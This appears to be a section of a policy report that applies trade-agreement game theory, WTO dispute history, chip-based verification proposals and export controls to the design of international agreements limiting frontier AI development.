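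The EU's new deal on its carbon charge suggests how importers behave when a restriction starts to hurt them. The deal allows temporary exemptions if EU prices keep rising, although the Parliament had opposed them, according to ABC Color's *La UE acuerda extender su arancel de carbono en frontera* (2026). Companies that had built their business on a foreign AI model would surely ask for exemptions too.

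Importing countries also have few AI rules of their own to defend. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other places that have no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, none required developers to evaluate their models. Most of these places would have to pass new laws before they could qualify for a certificate themselves.

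A club could instead put a tariff on goods that its members can easily buy elsewhere, such as Northland's wine or cars. This would be closer to the climate club and would make the threat more believable. But the penalty would no longer be linked to the danger, and Trager and colleagues rely on that link to argue that the bans are legal.

Certifying countries has one clear advantage over setting conditions for each sale. A certified country would have to regulate all its frontier developers, so the standards would apply wherever they sold their models. Conditions on sales may not have this effect. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether EU rules make AI models safer everywhere or only lead developers to write more documents for European customers.

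### What outsiders think of the club

A small group of like-minded countries could start sooner and would trust one another with more information. Trager and colleagues accept that other states would see such a group as less legitimate and might be less willing to follow its standards. They suggest starting small if necessary, intending to admit others later, and giving countries without frontier developers seats on the board. They also want the organisation to share safe AI technology, which would increase B for countries with little AI industry to protect.

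But they consider reserving seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for those most advanced in nuclear technology, because those countries might otherwise refuse to take part. Poorer countries could reasonably object that the states creating most of the risk would also have the most say over the rules. They have some grounds for suspicion. Schwab and colleagues note that none of the 11 countries from outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate its AI convention was African.

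Exempting poor countries, as Nordhaus would do for climate policy, might make the club look fairer, but a developer could then escape the rules by building a data centre in an exempt country. It would be safer to apply the standards everywhere and have richer members pay for monitoring in countries that cannot afford it.

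## Enforcement by retaliation

Trade agreements rely on the injured country to retaliate when another government breaks the rules, because no international police force can make that government lower a tariff and the WTO has no power to fine its members. Retaliation works only if governments care enough about future trade.

### When cheating doesn't pay

The tariff game between Northland and Southland was a prisoner's dilemma because each government chose only once. Suppose they now trade every year and have both promised to charge no tariffs, which is worth $25 million a year to each. If Northland breaks its promise, it gets $28.5 million in the first year, a gain of $3.5 million. Southland taxes Northland's wine in return. From the second year, Northland gets $24 million a year, $1 million less than if it had kept its promise.

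Governments give future years less weight than the present one. Let δ (delta) be the weight of next year relative to this year. If δ is 0.95, a loss of $1 next year counts as 95 cents today, and the same loss a year later counts as about 90 cents (0.95 × 0.95). If Northland loses L every year from then on, its total loss is

δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL/(1 − δ)

Northland has no reason to cheat if its one-time gain, G, is no larger than this total:

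G ≤ δL/(1 − δ)

With δ at 0.95, the future losses add up to $19 million, far more than the gain of $3.5 million. Northland would cheat only if δ were below about 0.78. That could happen if the government expected to lose the next election or thought the agreement would soon collapse anyway.

Northland must also believe the threat. Southland would carry it out in this example, because its own tariff raises its yearly gain from $20.5 million to $24 million. But both countries would then be better off ending the dispute. If Northland expects Southland to forgive it quickly, it will expect only a few years of losses, which weakens the threat.

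### From complaint to retaliation

The dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef went through every stage of the WTO procedure. The United States asked for consultations in January 1996. A complainant normally has to allow 60 days for these talks before it can ask for a panel. The talks failed, and a panel of three ruled against the ban in August 1997. The Europeans appealed and lost in January 1998, and an arbitrator gave them 15 months to comply.

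When the European Communities kept their ban on hormone-treated beef, the United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of European exports a year. Arbitrators cut this to $116.8 million, their estimate of American exporters' annual losses from the ban. The WTO authorised that amount in July 1999, three and a half years after the complaint, and the United States put 100 per cent duties on goods such as Roquefort cheese and truffles.

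The WTO's timetable allows about 15 months from the complaint to the end of an appeal, but large disputes often take much longer. After complaining about subsidies to Airbus, the United States waited 15 years for the WTO to authorise retaliation.

WTO rules cap retaliation at the harm that the violation causes, which helps to stop a dispute from growing into a trade war. Only harm that continues after the deadline for compliance counts. American ranchers therefore got nothing for the sales they lost between 1989, when Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef began, and the deadline. Retaliation did not end the ban either. The two sides settled in 2009, when Europe agreed to import more beef from cattle raised without hormones.

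The delay matters for the condition above because a tariff brings in money every year until the other side responds. If Southland's retaliation begins after four years, then in today's terms Northland gains about $13 million and later loses $16.3 million, so it still does worse by cheating. If retaliation begins after five years, Northland gains $15.8 million and loses $15.5 million, so it does better by cheating.

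That calculation assumes that Northland keeps its tariff permanently. A government can do better by withdrawing the tariff just before the retaliation starts. In March 2002 the United States put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and President Bush withdrew them a few weeks later, before the European Union could begin the retaliation it had prepared. The United States owed nothing for the sales that foreign mills had lost while the tariffs were in force.

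Retaliation under WTO rules does not deter this kind of temporary cheating. A government that cheats this way still risks that others will do the same or will trust it less in the next negotiation.

### Appeals without judges

A government that loses a WTO case can now avoid authorised retaliation by appealing. A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body can no longer hear appeals. It needed three judges for each case, and the United States blocked new appointments until too few remained in December 2019. It has had no judges since November 2020, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Tarifaço*. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said a case appealed this way "goes into the void", as The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports.

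Brazil faces this problem in the complaint it filed on 27 July 2026 about American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. Consultations in September failed. On 24 November the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel, but it cannot block a second request on its own, and Brazil could make one on 17 December, according to Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC*. Even if the panel rules for Brazil, the United States can appeal.

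At the same meeting in November, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start choosing new judges. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that this was the 102nd such proposal. The United States refused again, and any single member can block a decision. The United States argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that governments had never negotiated, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

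Some governments have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between members. China, Brazil and the EU belong to it. IDOS's *After Yaoundé* puts its membership at around 60, and the European Economic and Social Committee says the members account for about 60 per cent of world trade. But the United States has not joined, so the arrangement cannot help Brazil in this case.

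Reform is moving slowly. Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and failed to agree on a one-page statement and a plan for further talks. The Centre for European Reform's *WTO reform after Yaoundé* explains that Brazil and Turkey blocked a longer ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, and that the United States then refused to endorse the statement on reform. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. Members are discussing dispute settlement separately, and in September they agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026). One option they have since discussed is making panel rulings final.

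Okonjo-Iweala insists that the system still works, and governments still use it. The Jakarta Post counts 55 new cases by October 2026, despite the Appellate Body's paralysis. That is about eight a year, compared with about 24 a year from 1995 to 2019. A ruling can help governments negotiate even if it isn't binding. A panel ruled in July 2026 on China's complaint about Turkish measures on electric vehicles, and both sides have repeatedly asked the WTO to delay adopting the ruling while they look for a settlement.

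The WTO never had its own means of enforcement. It ruled on which governments had broken the rules and how much retaliation was fair. Without an accepted ruling, each side can regard its own tariffs as justified retaliation and the other's as a new violation. An AI agreement would have the same problem if its members disagreed about whether a secret training run had taken place.

### The security exception

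A government can also argue that trade rules do not restrict it in matters of security. The GATT allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military, or takes place during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

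For decades governments disagreed about whether a tribunal could review such a claim. In 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods travelling through its territory to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained. Russia replied that only it could judge its security needs. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that a panel could not review them.

In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. An emergency could include armed conflict or a serious crisis between states, and relations between Russia and Ukraine clearly qualified. A government could largely define its own essential security interests if it did so in good faith. The panel then asked only whether the restrictions were a plausible way of protecting those interests, and it ruled in Russia's favor.

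The United States lost under a similar test in December 2022. Four panels examined its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium after China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. The United States said that excess production abroad threatened the metal industries its military relied on. The panels found that an emergency in international relations had to be comparable in gravity to a war, and that this situation was not. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no judges.

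Three days after the steel rulings, China complained to the WTO about the controls the United States had placed on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that October. The United States answered that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions. Two years later, the case had not gone beyond consultations.

A panel might well accept the security argument for AI chips, even though one rejected it for steel. The same chips can train a medical chatbot or a system that selects military targets, so a government can argue that they indirectly supply a foreign military. It would not have to prove an emergency. AI services fall under a similar exception in the services agreement. A government could use these exceptions to defend a ban on foreign models, and a rival could defend its own ban the same way.

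This freedom makes AI controls easier to adopt, including the trade bans in a certification scheme. But trade law therefore gives little protection to a country that complies with an AI agreement and still faces restrictions. The United States has suggested that a government harmed by a security measure could bring a non-violation complaint, but this would compensate it only for lost trade.

### Do treaties change what states do?

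Trade treaties have a good record compared with treaties on other subjects. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies. According to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work*, only about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail for the researchers to combine their results.

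The review compared treaties on six subjects: trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security. Only those on trade and finance had measurable effects that their drafters intended. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that studies linked the GATT with less child labour, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more. They suggest that some repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences for breaking them.

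Hoffman and colleagues also examined treaty design, but only for treaties on subjects other than trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to make these treaties more effective, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not.

Trager and colleagues cite the review in support of their plan to enforce AI standards through market access. They say that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work, and elsewhere that enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance laws are the most likely to succeed. The review found that treaties about trade and finance worked and, in a separate comparison, that enforcement seemed to help other treaties. It tested neither of their claims, and it did not measure the effect of adding a trade penalty to a treaty about another subject.

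The abstract by Hoffman and colleagues is easy to misread because it lists the exceptions as "international trade and financial laws and treaties with enforcement mechanisms", which sounds like one group. Their results still somewhat support the plan, since a trade penalty is a form of enforcement. The ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, is more direct evidence, but it is only one case.

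Comparing treaties across subjects also doesn't show why trade treaties work. *International trade and investment law* quotes the judgment that trade treaties are almost always more enforceable than those on health, human rights, labour and the environment. Their success could therefore come from stronger enforcement, or from exporters, who want the treaties to succeed and watch for violations.

A more basic objection is that governments often comply with treaties because they promise little more than they would have done anyway, as the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996. Consistent with this, Poirier and Hoffman report that studies found larger effects when a treaty was signed than when it was ratified or took legal force. They think negotiating may itself change how governments behave, but the governments could also have signed because they were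 already changing their behavior.

The American tariffs that Broda and colleagues studied are some evidence against the objection in the case of trade, since they were far lower for WTO members than for the few countries outside the agreement. Hostile relations with some of those countries explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that the United States would have charged everyone the lower rates without an agreement.

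An AI treaty could achieve perfect compliance by banning only what no developer plans to do. A limit that stopped a leading developer from training its next model would be much more demanding. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that demanding promises need stronger enforcement, because governments gain more by breaking them.

### What a lasting lead does to the condition

Trade and AI agreements differ in how countries can detect violations and respond to them. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade, where countries enforce agreements through reciprocity, with disarmament, where every state has an interest in whether any single state complies, so treaties use independent inspectors. An agreement to limit AI training would be closer to disarmament, even if its members used trade penalties.

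Suppose that Northland secretly trains a model larger than an AI treaty allows. Let *p* be the chance that other countries find out, and *k* the number of years before their punishment begins. The condition for keeping the promise becomes

G ≤ pδᵏL/(1 − δ)

If detection is certain and punishment starts the next year, this is the same as the trade condition. The table uses invented figures in billions of dollars. Punishment costs Northland $10 billion a year, and δ is again 0.95.

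| What Northland expects | Gain from cheating | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gain; certain punishment from next year | 100 | 190 |
| One-time gain; 50 per cent chance of punishment, starting after three years | 100 | 86 |
| One-time gain; certain punishment from next year, for only five years | 100 | 43 |
| Lasting lead worth 12 a year; certain punishment from next year | 240 | 190 |

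Northland keeps its promise only in the top row. In the second row, it breaks the promise because detection is slow and uncertain. A foreign government may not learn about a training run until long after it has ended.

Punishment might last only a few years, as in the third row, because the cheater's AI makes the cheater harder to punish. Other countries may lift their penalties to get access to the new model. In trade, breaking a promise rarely makes a country so strong that others can no longer retaliate.

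Retaliation is even weaker against a lead that lasts. In the bottom row, Northland gains $12 billion every year, so a yearly punishment of $10 billion never outweighs the gain. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest between states would also care little about trade in later years, so its δ would be low.

The danger to Northland itself is a reason against the training run. If its government thought the run had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the country $2 trillion, the expected cost would be $100 billion, which would cancel the whole gain in the first three rows. But a government that trusts its own engineers may think the chance is much smaller, and only its own estimate affects its decision.

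When deterrence fails, other countries have more to lose under an AI agreement than under a trade agreement. If Northland raises a tariff, Southland loses some sales and can retaliate until Northland gives in. But retaliation cannot undo the deaths if Northland's model helps someone start a pandemic. An AI agreement therefore has to prevent nearly every serious violation, while a trade agreement can survive many small ones.

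The WTO's cap, which limits retaliation to the equivalent of the harm done, would also work poorly for AI. If Northland trains a dangerous model and nobody has yet been hurt, the permitted retaliation is zero. Members would need the right to punish a country for creating a risk, and the penalty would have to be larger than the expected harm to make up for violations that nobody detects.

### Verification through chips and data centres

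Inspection could make detection faster and more likely. If it raised the chance of punishment to 90 per cent and let punishment start the next year, the figure in the second row would rise from $86 billion to $171 billion, and Northland would keep its promise.

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are easier to count than lines of code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips rather than hoping to discover secret data centres. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting the chips at each declared site and installing cameras to check that nobody removes any. Future chips could report their location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

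Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Each data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check its accuracy. If the record accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run. But the rerun needs a computing centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets.

Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The chips could answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access.

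*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: preventing misuse at monitored sites, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two to remain technically possible even if dangerous models come to need much less computing power. Inspectors can shut down a monitored site. Governments could track new chips from the factory because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, the machines that produce them, or the memory they need.

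Hidden chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has located about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to companies. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 100,000 hidden chips could fill ten 10-megawatt data centres, the size below which satellites may miss them.

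More efficient training methods would make this worse, because a smaller hidden site could be enough to break the agreement. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

Better hardware would help, but much of it does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. A meter built into each chip, for example, could count its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to install widely. Software can already recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use, but that figure comes from data centres whose operators were not trying to hide anything.

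Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors will find, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. In the condition above, such a seal raises *p*. But it does little about a lasting lead, since Northland cheats even in the bottom row of the table, where detection is certain.

To prevent Northland from gaining a lasting lead, inspectors would have to discover the training run before it ended, and someone would have to stop it. A large run can take months, which leaves time to act at a monitored site where inspectors can have the power cut off. If the site is hidden or its government refuses to cooperate, the other members could only impose penalties, which may be too small.

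Checking the quality of safety tests is harder than counting chips. Scher and Thiergart describe secure chips that could run an agreed test on a foreign model without revealing the model or the test. That would show that the developer had submitted the right model, but researchers still don't know how to test for many important properties. Treaty members could therefore verify a limit on computing power long before they could verify that a model was safe.

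Governments would also have to agree to let inspectors see things they now keep secret. The GATT's security exception allows a member to withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If an AI treaty copied that clause, a government could lawfully keep inspectors out of the data centre they most needed to see.

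## What changes when few countries develop the technology

In a tariff negotiation, each government usually has tariffs that the other wants reduced. If Southland taxes Northland's wine and Northland taxes Southland's bicycles, they can agree to cut both taxes. Most countries have nothing similar to offer in a negotiation over frontier AI, because they have no large training runs that they could promise to limit in return for limits elsewhere.

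### How few countries there are

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Schwab and colleagues used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in a California law. According to outside estimates, no company based in the EU or the 19 other places they studied had trained a model that large by 30 July 2026. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but their models fall below the threshold.

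The chips come from a different group of countries. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells, and most of the specialised memory comes from South Korea. So more governments could interrupt the chip supply than could order a frontier developer to stop.

The cost of developing AI makes it hard for other countries to catch up. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) lists an estimated $3.1 billion of US government spending on AI research in 2024, a Saudi plan to invest $40 billion, and a European plan to invest €200 billion. These figures aren't directly comparable because some are research budgets and others are investment plans, but Aaronson is surely right that most countries cannot match them.

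The use of AI is much less concentrated than its development. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. If the gap stays near that small, a country that cannot train a frontier model can soon run one nearly as capable. A treaty to limit training might need only a few members, while a treaty to prevent misuse would need many more, unless the developers also agreed to stop publishing weights.

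### Paying for restraint with something else

Suppose Northland has the only frontier developer. A limit on training would cost Northland $4 million a year, after counting its own gain in safety, and would reduce the expected harm to Southland by $10 million. The two countries together would be better off with the limit, but Northland refuses because Southland has no training to limit in return.

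Southland could offer to drop its wine tariff instead. In the earlier tariff game, a country that dropped its tariff alone lost $3.5 million and its partner gained $4.5 million. With that concession, Northland ends up $0.5 million better off and Southland $6.5 million better off. Combining two issues in one bargain is called issue linkage. Here the tariff cut is also better than cash, because it is worth more to Northland than it costs Southland.

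However, Southland may have no tariff left to drop. Most rich countries promised decades ago to keep their industrial tariffs low, and raising them now would break that promise. Most-favoured-nation treatment also makes a new cut more expensive, because it would apply even to WTO members that had done nothing about AI. A regional trade agreement could avoid this problem, but it would have to cover much more than wine.

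If ten countries would benefit from Northland's restraint, each would prefer the other nine to pay for it. And if Northland knows that others will pay, it can announce a reckless project just to be paid for cancelling it. This would be harder if the countries paid for a permanent limit that inspectors can check, rather than for each cancelled project.

### What countries without developers have

Chip-making equipment gives a government the most obvious leverage, since nobody could replace the Dutch company ASML's machines for years. The Dutch government used this leverage in 2023, when it restricted exports of some machines to China after American officials pressed it to. The countries that control the chip supply would find it hard to use the same leverage to restrain American developers, because they depend heavily on American technology and several depend on American military protection.

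Minerals have worked as leverage for China, which is itself a developer. It had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026. Controls on rare earths would be a stronger threat, but using them would destroy the trade truce. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needed to hold off on reimposing them. A smaller mineral exporter would have less power, particularly if its buyers could use other mines or if another country refined its ore.

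Cheap energy and sites for data centres attract developers. A host government could insist on inspections and cut the power if a developer broke the rules. But hosts compete with one another, so a developer that dislikes one government's conditions can look for one that asks for less. Hosts also need chips. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for shipments of some advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it feared that companies there would pass them on. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, American officials will consider how effective each country's own export controls are, and may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. For these five countries, the stronger pressure currently comes from the chip supplier.

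Data and markets are more widely available. Indian officials have called their citizens' data a sovereign asset, and by 2024 the EU had approved only 15 countries for the free transfer of Europeans' personal data, as Aaronson notes. Developers want varied data, but a government that withholds its citizens' records may get models that work badly in its languages. Similarly, a government that closes its market to the best models leaves its citizens with worse ones.

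Countries without developers can also help enforce a limit. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, a company could try to escape the limit by renting a data centre in a third country. The two governments would then need that country's help, even if it had never trained a large model. Schwab and colleagues report that much of the AI policy in the places they studied aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, through access to computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. Many of these governments consider this more urgent than reducing risk. Developing countries could therefore offer to enforce the limit in return for computing power, which a leading AI country could provide more easily than it could halt its own research.

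### When two governments can settle it

Having few developers has advantages too. Two governments can reach an agreement without waiting for a hundred others, and each can concentrate its inspectors on the other. Each also gets a larger share of the benefit from its own restraint, so it has less reason to free-ride. The Montreal Protocol was easier to agree on and monitor because few companies made CFCs when governments negotiated it. Two trade disputes among a few producers, however, had much less satisfactory results.

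**Memory chips.** In 1985 American companies complained that Japanese companies, which made most of the world's memory chips at the time, were selling them below cost and that Japan was keeping American chips out of its market. The two governments signed an agreement in 1986, little more than a year after the main complaints. Japan promised to prevent sales below cost in the United States and other countries and to help foreign companies sell more in Japan. The United States suspended its trade cases. American officials used each Japanese company's cost data to set its minimum U.S. price, which was feasible because there were only a handful of companies.

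Monitoring sales in other countries was harder. Japanese chips were still selling cheaply there in early 1987, and foreign companies had gained little in Japan. That April, the United States put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. Retaliation came far faster than in most of the disputes in the previous section because the United States did not spend several years going through a WTO-style panel. Japan's government also pressed its companies to cut production.

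The agreement's effects on everyone else were less encouraging. Memory chips became scarce in 1988, and computer makers in the United States and Europe had to pay more for them. The European Community, which had no part in the agreement, complained to the GATT, and a panel ruled in 1988 that Japan had illegally restricted exports by controlling the prices of chips sold to other countries. Japanese chipmakers profited from the high prices, and so did South Korean companies, which were not bound by the agreement and expanded quickly.

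A secret side letter caused a different problem. It mentioned the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have more than 20 per cent of Japan's chip market within five years. American officials treated this as a promise, while Japanese officials insisted it was only a hope. The two governments put the figure into a new public agreement in 1991, and the foreign share passed 20 per cent at the end of 1992. A vague private understanding about AI could lead to a similar dispute, and governments may not have six years to resolve it if the agreement concerns safety.

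**Large aircraft.** Boeing and Airbus have dominated the market for large passenger jets since the late 1990s, so the United States and the European Union only had to negotiate with each other. In 1992 they agreed to limit direct government support to a third of the cost of developing a new aircraft. In 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and complained to the WTO, and the EU filed its own complaint about support for Boeing. The WTO eventually authorised the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion of trade a year and the EU to retaliate against about $4 billion.

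Both sides imposed tariffs, including on wine and other goods unrelated to aircraft. In June 2021 they suspended them for five years. They also promised to finance their manufacturers on market terms and to work together against unfair support in other countries, by which they mainly meant China. But the truce did not settle how much help each government could give, and it was due to end in the summer of 2026.

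It also failed to keep aircraft out of other trade disputes. In April 2025 the United States put a new 10 per cent tariff on most imports, including European aircraft, and the EU listed Boeing aircraft among the goods it might target in retaliation. The United States exempted aircraft that September as part of a wider deal with the EU. By then there was also a third producer, and a Chinese airline had been flying passengers on the Chinese-built C919 since 2023.

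Both disputes support the claim that a few producers can easily negotiate and watch one another, but not the claim that they will then agree on restraint. American and European officials knew a great deal about each other's subsidies and still fought over them for 17 years, because neither side would risk losing the industry. The chip agreement held better, but it raised prices, which benefited a producer outside it. A limit on the leading AI developers could have the same effect, because the slower they go, the more a company in a third country gains by catching up.

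### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer to share some of its discoveries if its closest rival gives up the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain in *The IAEA Solution* and compare it with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, two countries build up knowledge of ordinary AI. In each period, a country decides whether to pay for research, which has a certain probability of leading to a discovery. Any discovery may produce transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both countries. A country gets the full benefit of knowledge that only it has, and half the benefit once the other country has it too.

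Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the agreement ends and both race. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs 1 per period and has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period and has a 10 per cent chance of leading to transformative AI. The winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each country that does research causes accidents with an expected loss of 0.25 to both itself and its rival. Future payoffs lose 5 per cent of their value every period.

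Without a deal, a laggard in this example always wants to do research. Catching up by one discovery brings it 0.45 per period from then on, worth 8.55 in total at this discount rate. With a 40 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is about 3.4, well above the 1.25 it loses through the cost of research and its own accidents. The deal gives it nearly the same flow of knowledge without those losses, and it gives up only the chance to reach transformative AI first.

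The leader also has to want the deal. If it keeps a discovery to itself instead of sharing an older one, it saves 0.45 per period, but it starts a race that it might lose. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, measured in discoveries:

| Gap between leader and laggard | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts | refuses | race |
| 2 | accepts | accepts | bargain |
| 3 or more | refuses | accepts | race |

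Both countries accept the bargain only when the gap between them is moderate, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. When the gap is small, the laggard refuses because it thinks it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is large, the leader sees no reason to give anything to a rival that will probably lose anyway. The effect doesn't always hold. If ordinary AI is worth little, for example, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up. If ordinary AI is worth a great deal, the countries race because there is no gap at which both accept the bargain.

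Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal however far behind it is, but the leader always refuses because losing would hurt it too little to justify the deal. In most of the racing models discussed earlier, a larger prize made racing worse, but in this model the fear of losing gives the leader a reason to make concessions to its rival.

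In some cases, cash works less well than sharing knowledge. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out and shares nothing, the gap grows with each discovery until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before the payments stopped. The leader can foresee that too, so it may never start paying. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

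The bargain can also hold when monitoring is poor. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. Cheating is often not worth the expense if transformative AI is still far away or accidents are very harmful. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares on a fixed schedule. That agreement can collapse through bad luck. If the leader goes long enough without a discovery, the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to share, which the laggard cannot distinguish from cheating.

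The nuclear precedent fits part of the model. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that their treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but many countries refused to accept a permanent division between those with weapons and those without. The superpowers were most worried about the countries that could soon build a bomb. They added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

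Other factors, including American security guarantees to allies, also limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, which is the obvious danger of sharing the technology. One of those studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

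The model is less reassuring for AI. A power station can run on uranium that is unsuitable for a bomb, so inspectors can enforce a boundary between civilian and military use. In the model, ordinary AI and transformative AI come from the same line of research, so every shared discovery brings the laggard closer to transformative AI. The laggard also has to accept that it will lose the race. If its government thinks a rival's superintelligence would end its independence, it may keep racing even with a poor chance of winning. The leader also continues its own research, and an accident there could still harm everyone.

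The bargain also offers little to a country with no chance of catching up. In the example, the leader compensates only a rival close enough to threaten it. The guarantees in the nuclear treaty were open to every country that gave up weapons, but the superpowers offered them largely because a few of those countries were close to having a bomb. Poorer countries might do better negotiating alongside a middle power with real technical ability than negotiating alone.

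### Export controls as a concession in reverse

A tariff concession lets foreign companies sell more, whereas an export control stops them from buying. Stafford and Trager count not imposing such controls as one way for the leader to share technology. The United States could therefore in principle offer China access to chips in exchange for restraint, though at present it mostly withholds that access.

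Aaronson argues that governments that limit foreign access to chips, data or capital can harm other countries, as tariffs did in the 1930s. She draws on the economist Joan Robinson, who wrote in 1937 about "beggar-my-neighbour" policies, with which governments protected jobs at home by moving unemployment abroad. Aaronson calls the United States an extreme example of a country limiting access, and writes that one might argue it is using beggar-my-neighbour policies against China. Most countries have not adopted such policies. Those that have are mainly rich and already strong in AI, and she expects their policies to reduce trust between governments.

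An export control differs from Northland's tariff on bicycles, which collected money from foreign factories for the treasury. It brings in no revenue and costs the home country's chipmakers sales. The government accepts that loss because it wants its rival to have less of the technology, whereas harm to the other country was a side effect in the tariff game.

Who benefits from an export control on chips depends on what the rival would have done with them. If the control stops a careless developer from building a dangerous model, people everywhere benefit, including in the country that cannot buy the chips. If it only gives the exporting country a longer lead, that country gains and the others lose. One test is whether the exporting country accepts a similar limit on its own developers, which the United States has not done.

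On 16 November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to cover remote use of chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in its calculations. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide that much, which is far too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Chips already installed abroad can also need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a restricted company.

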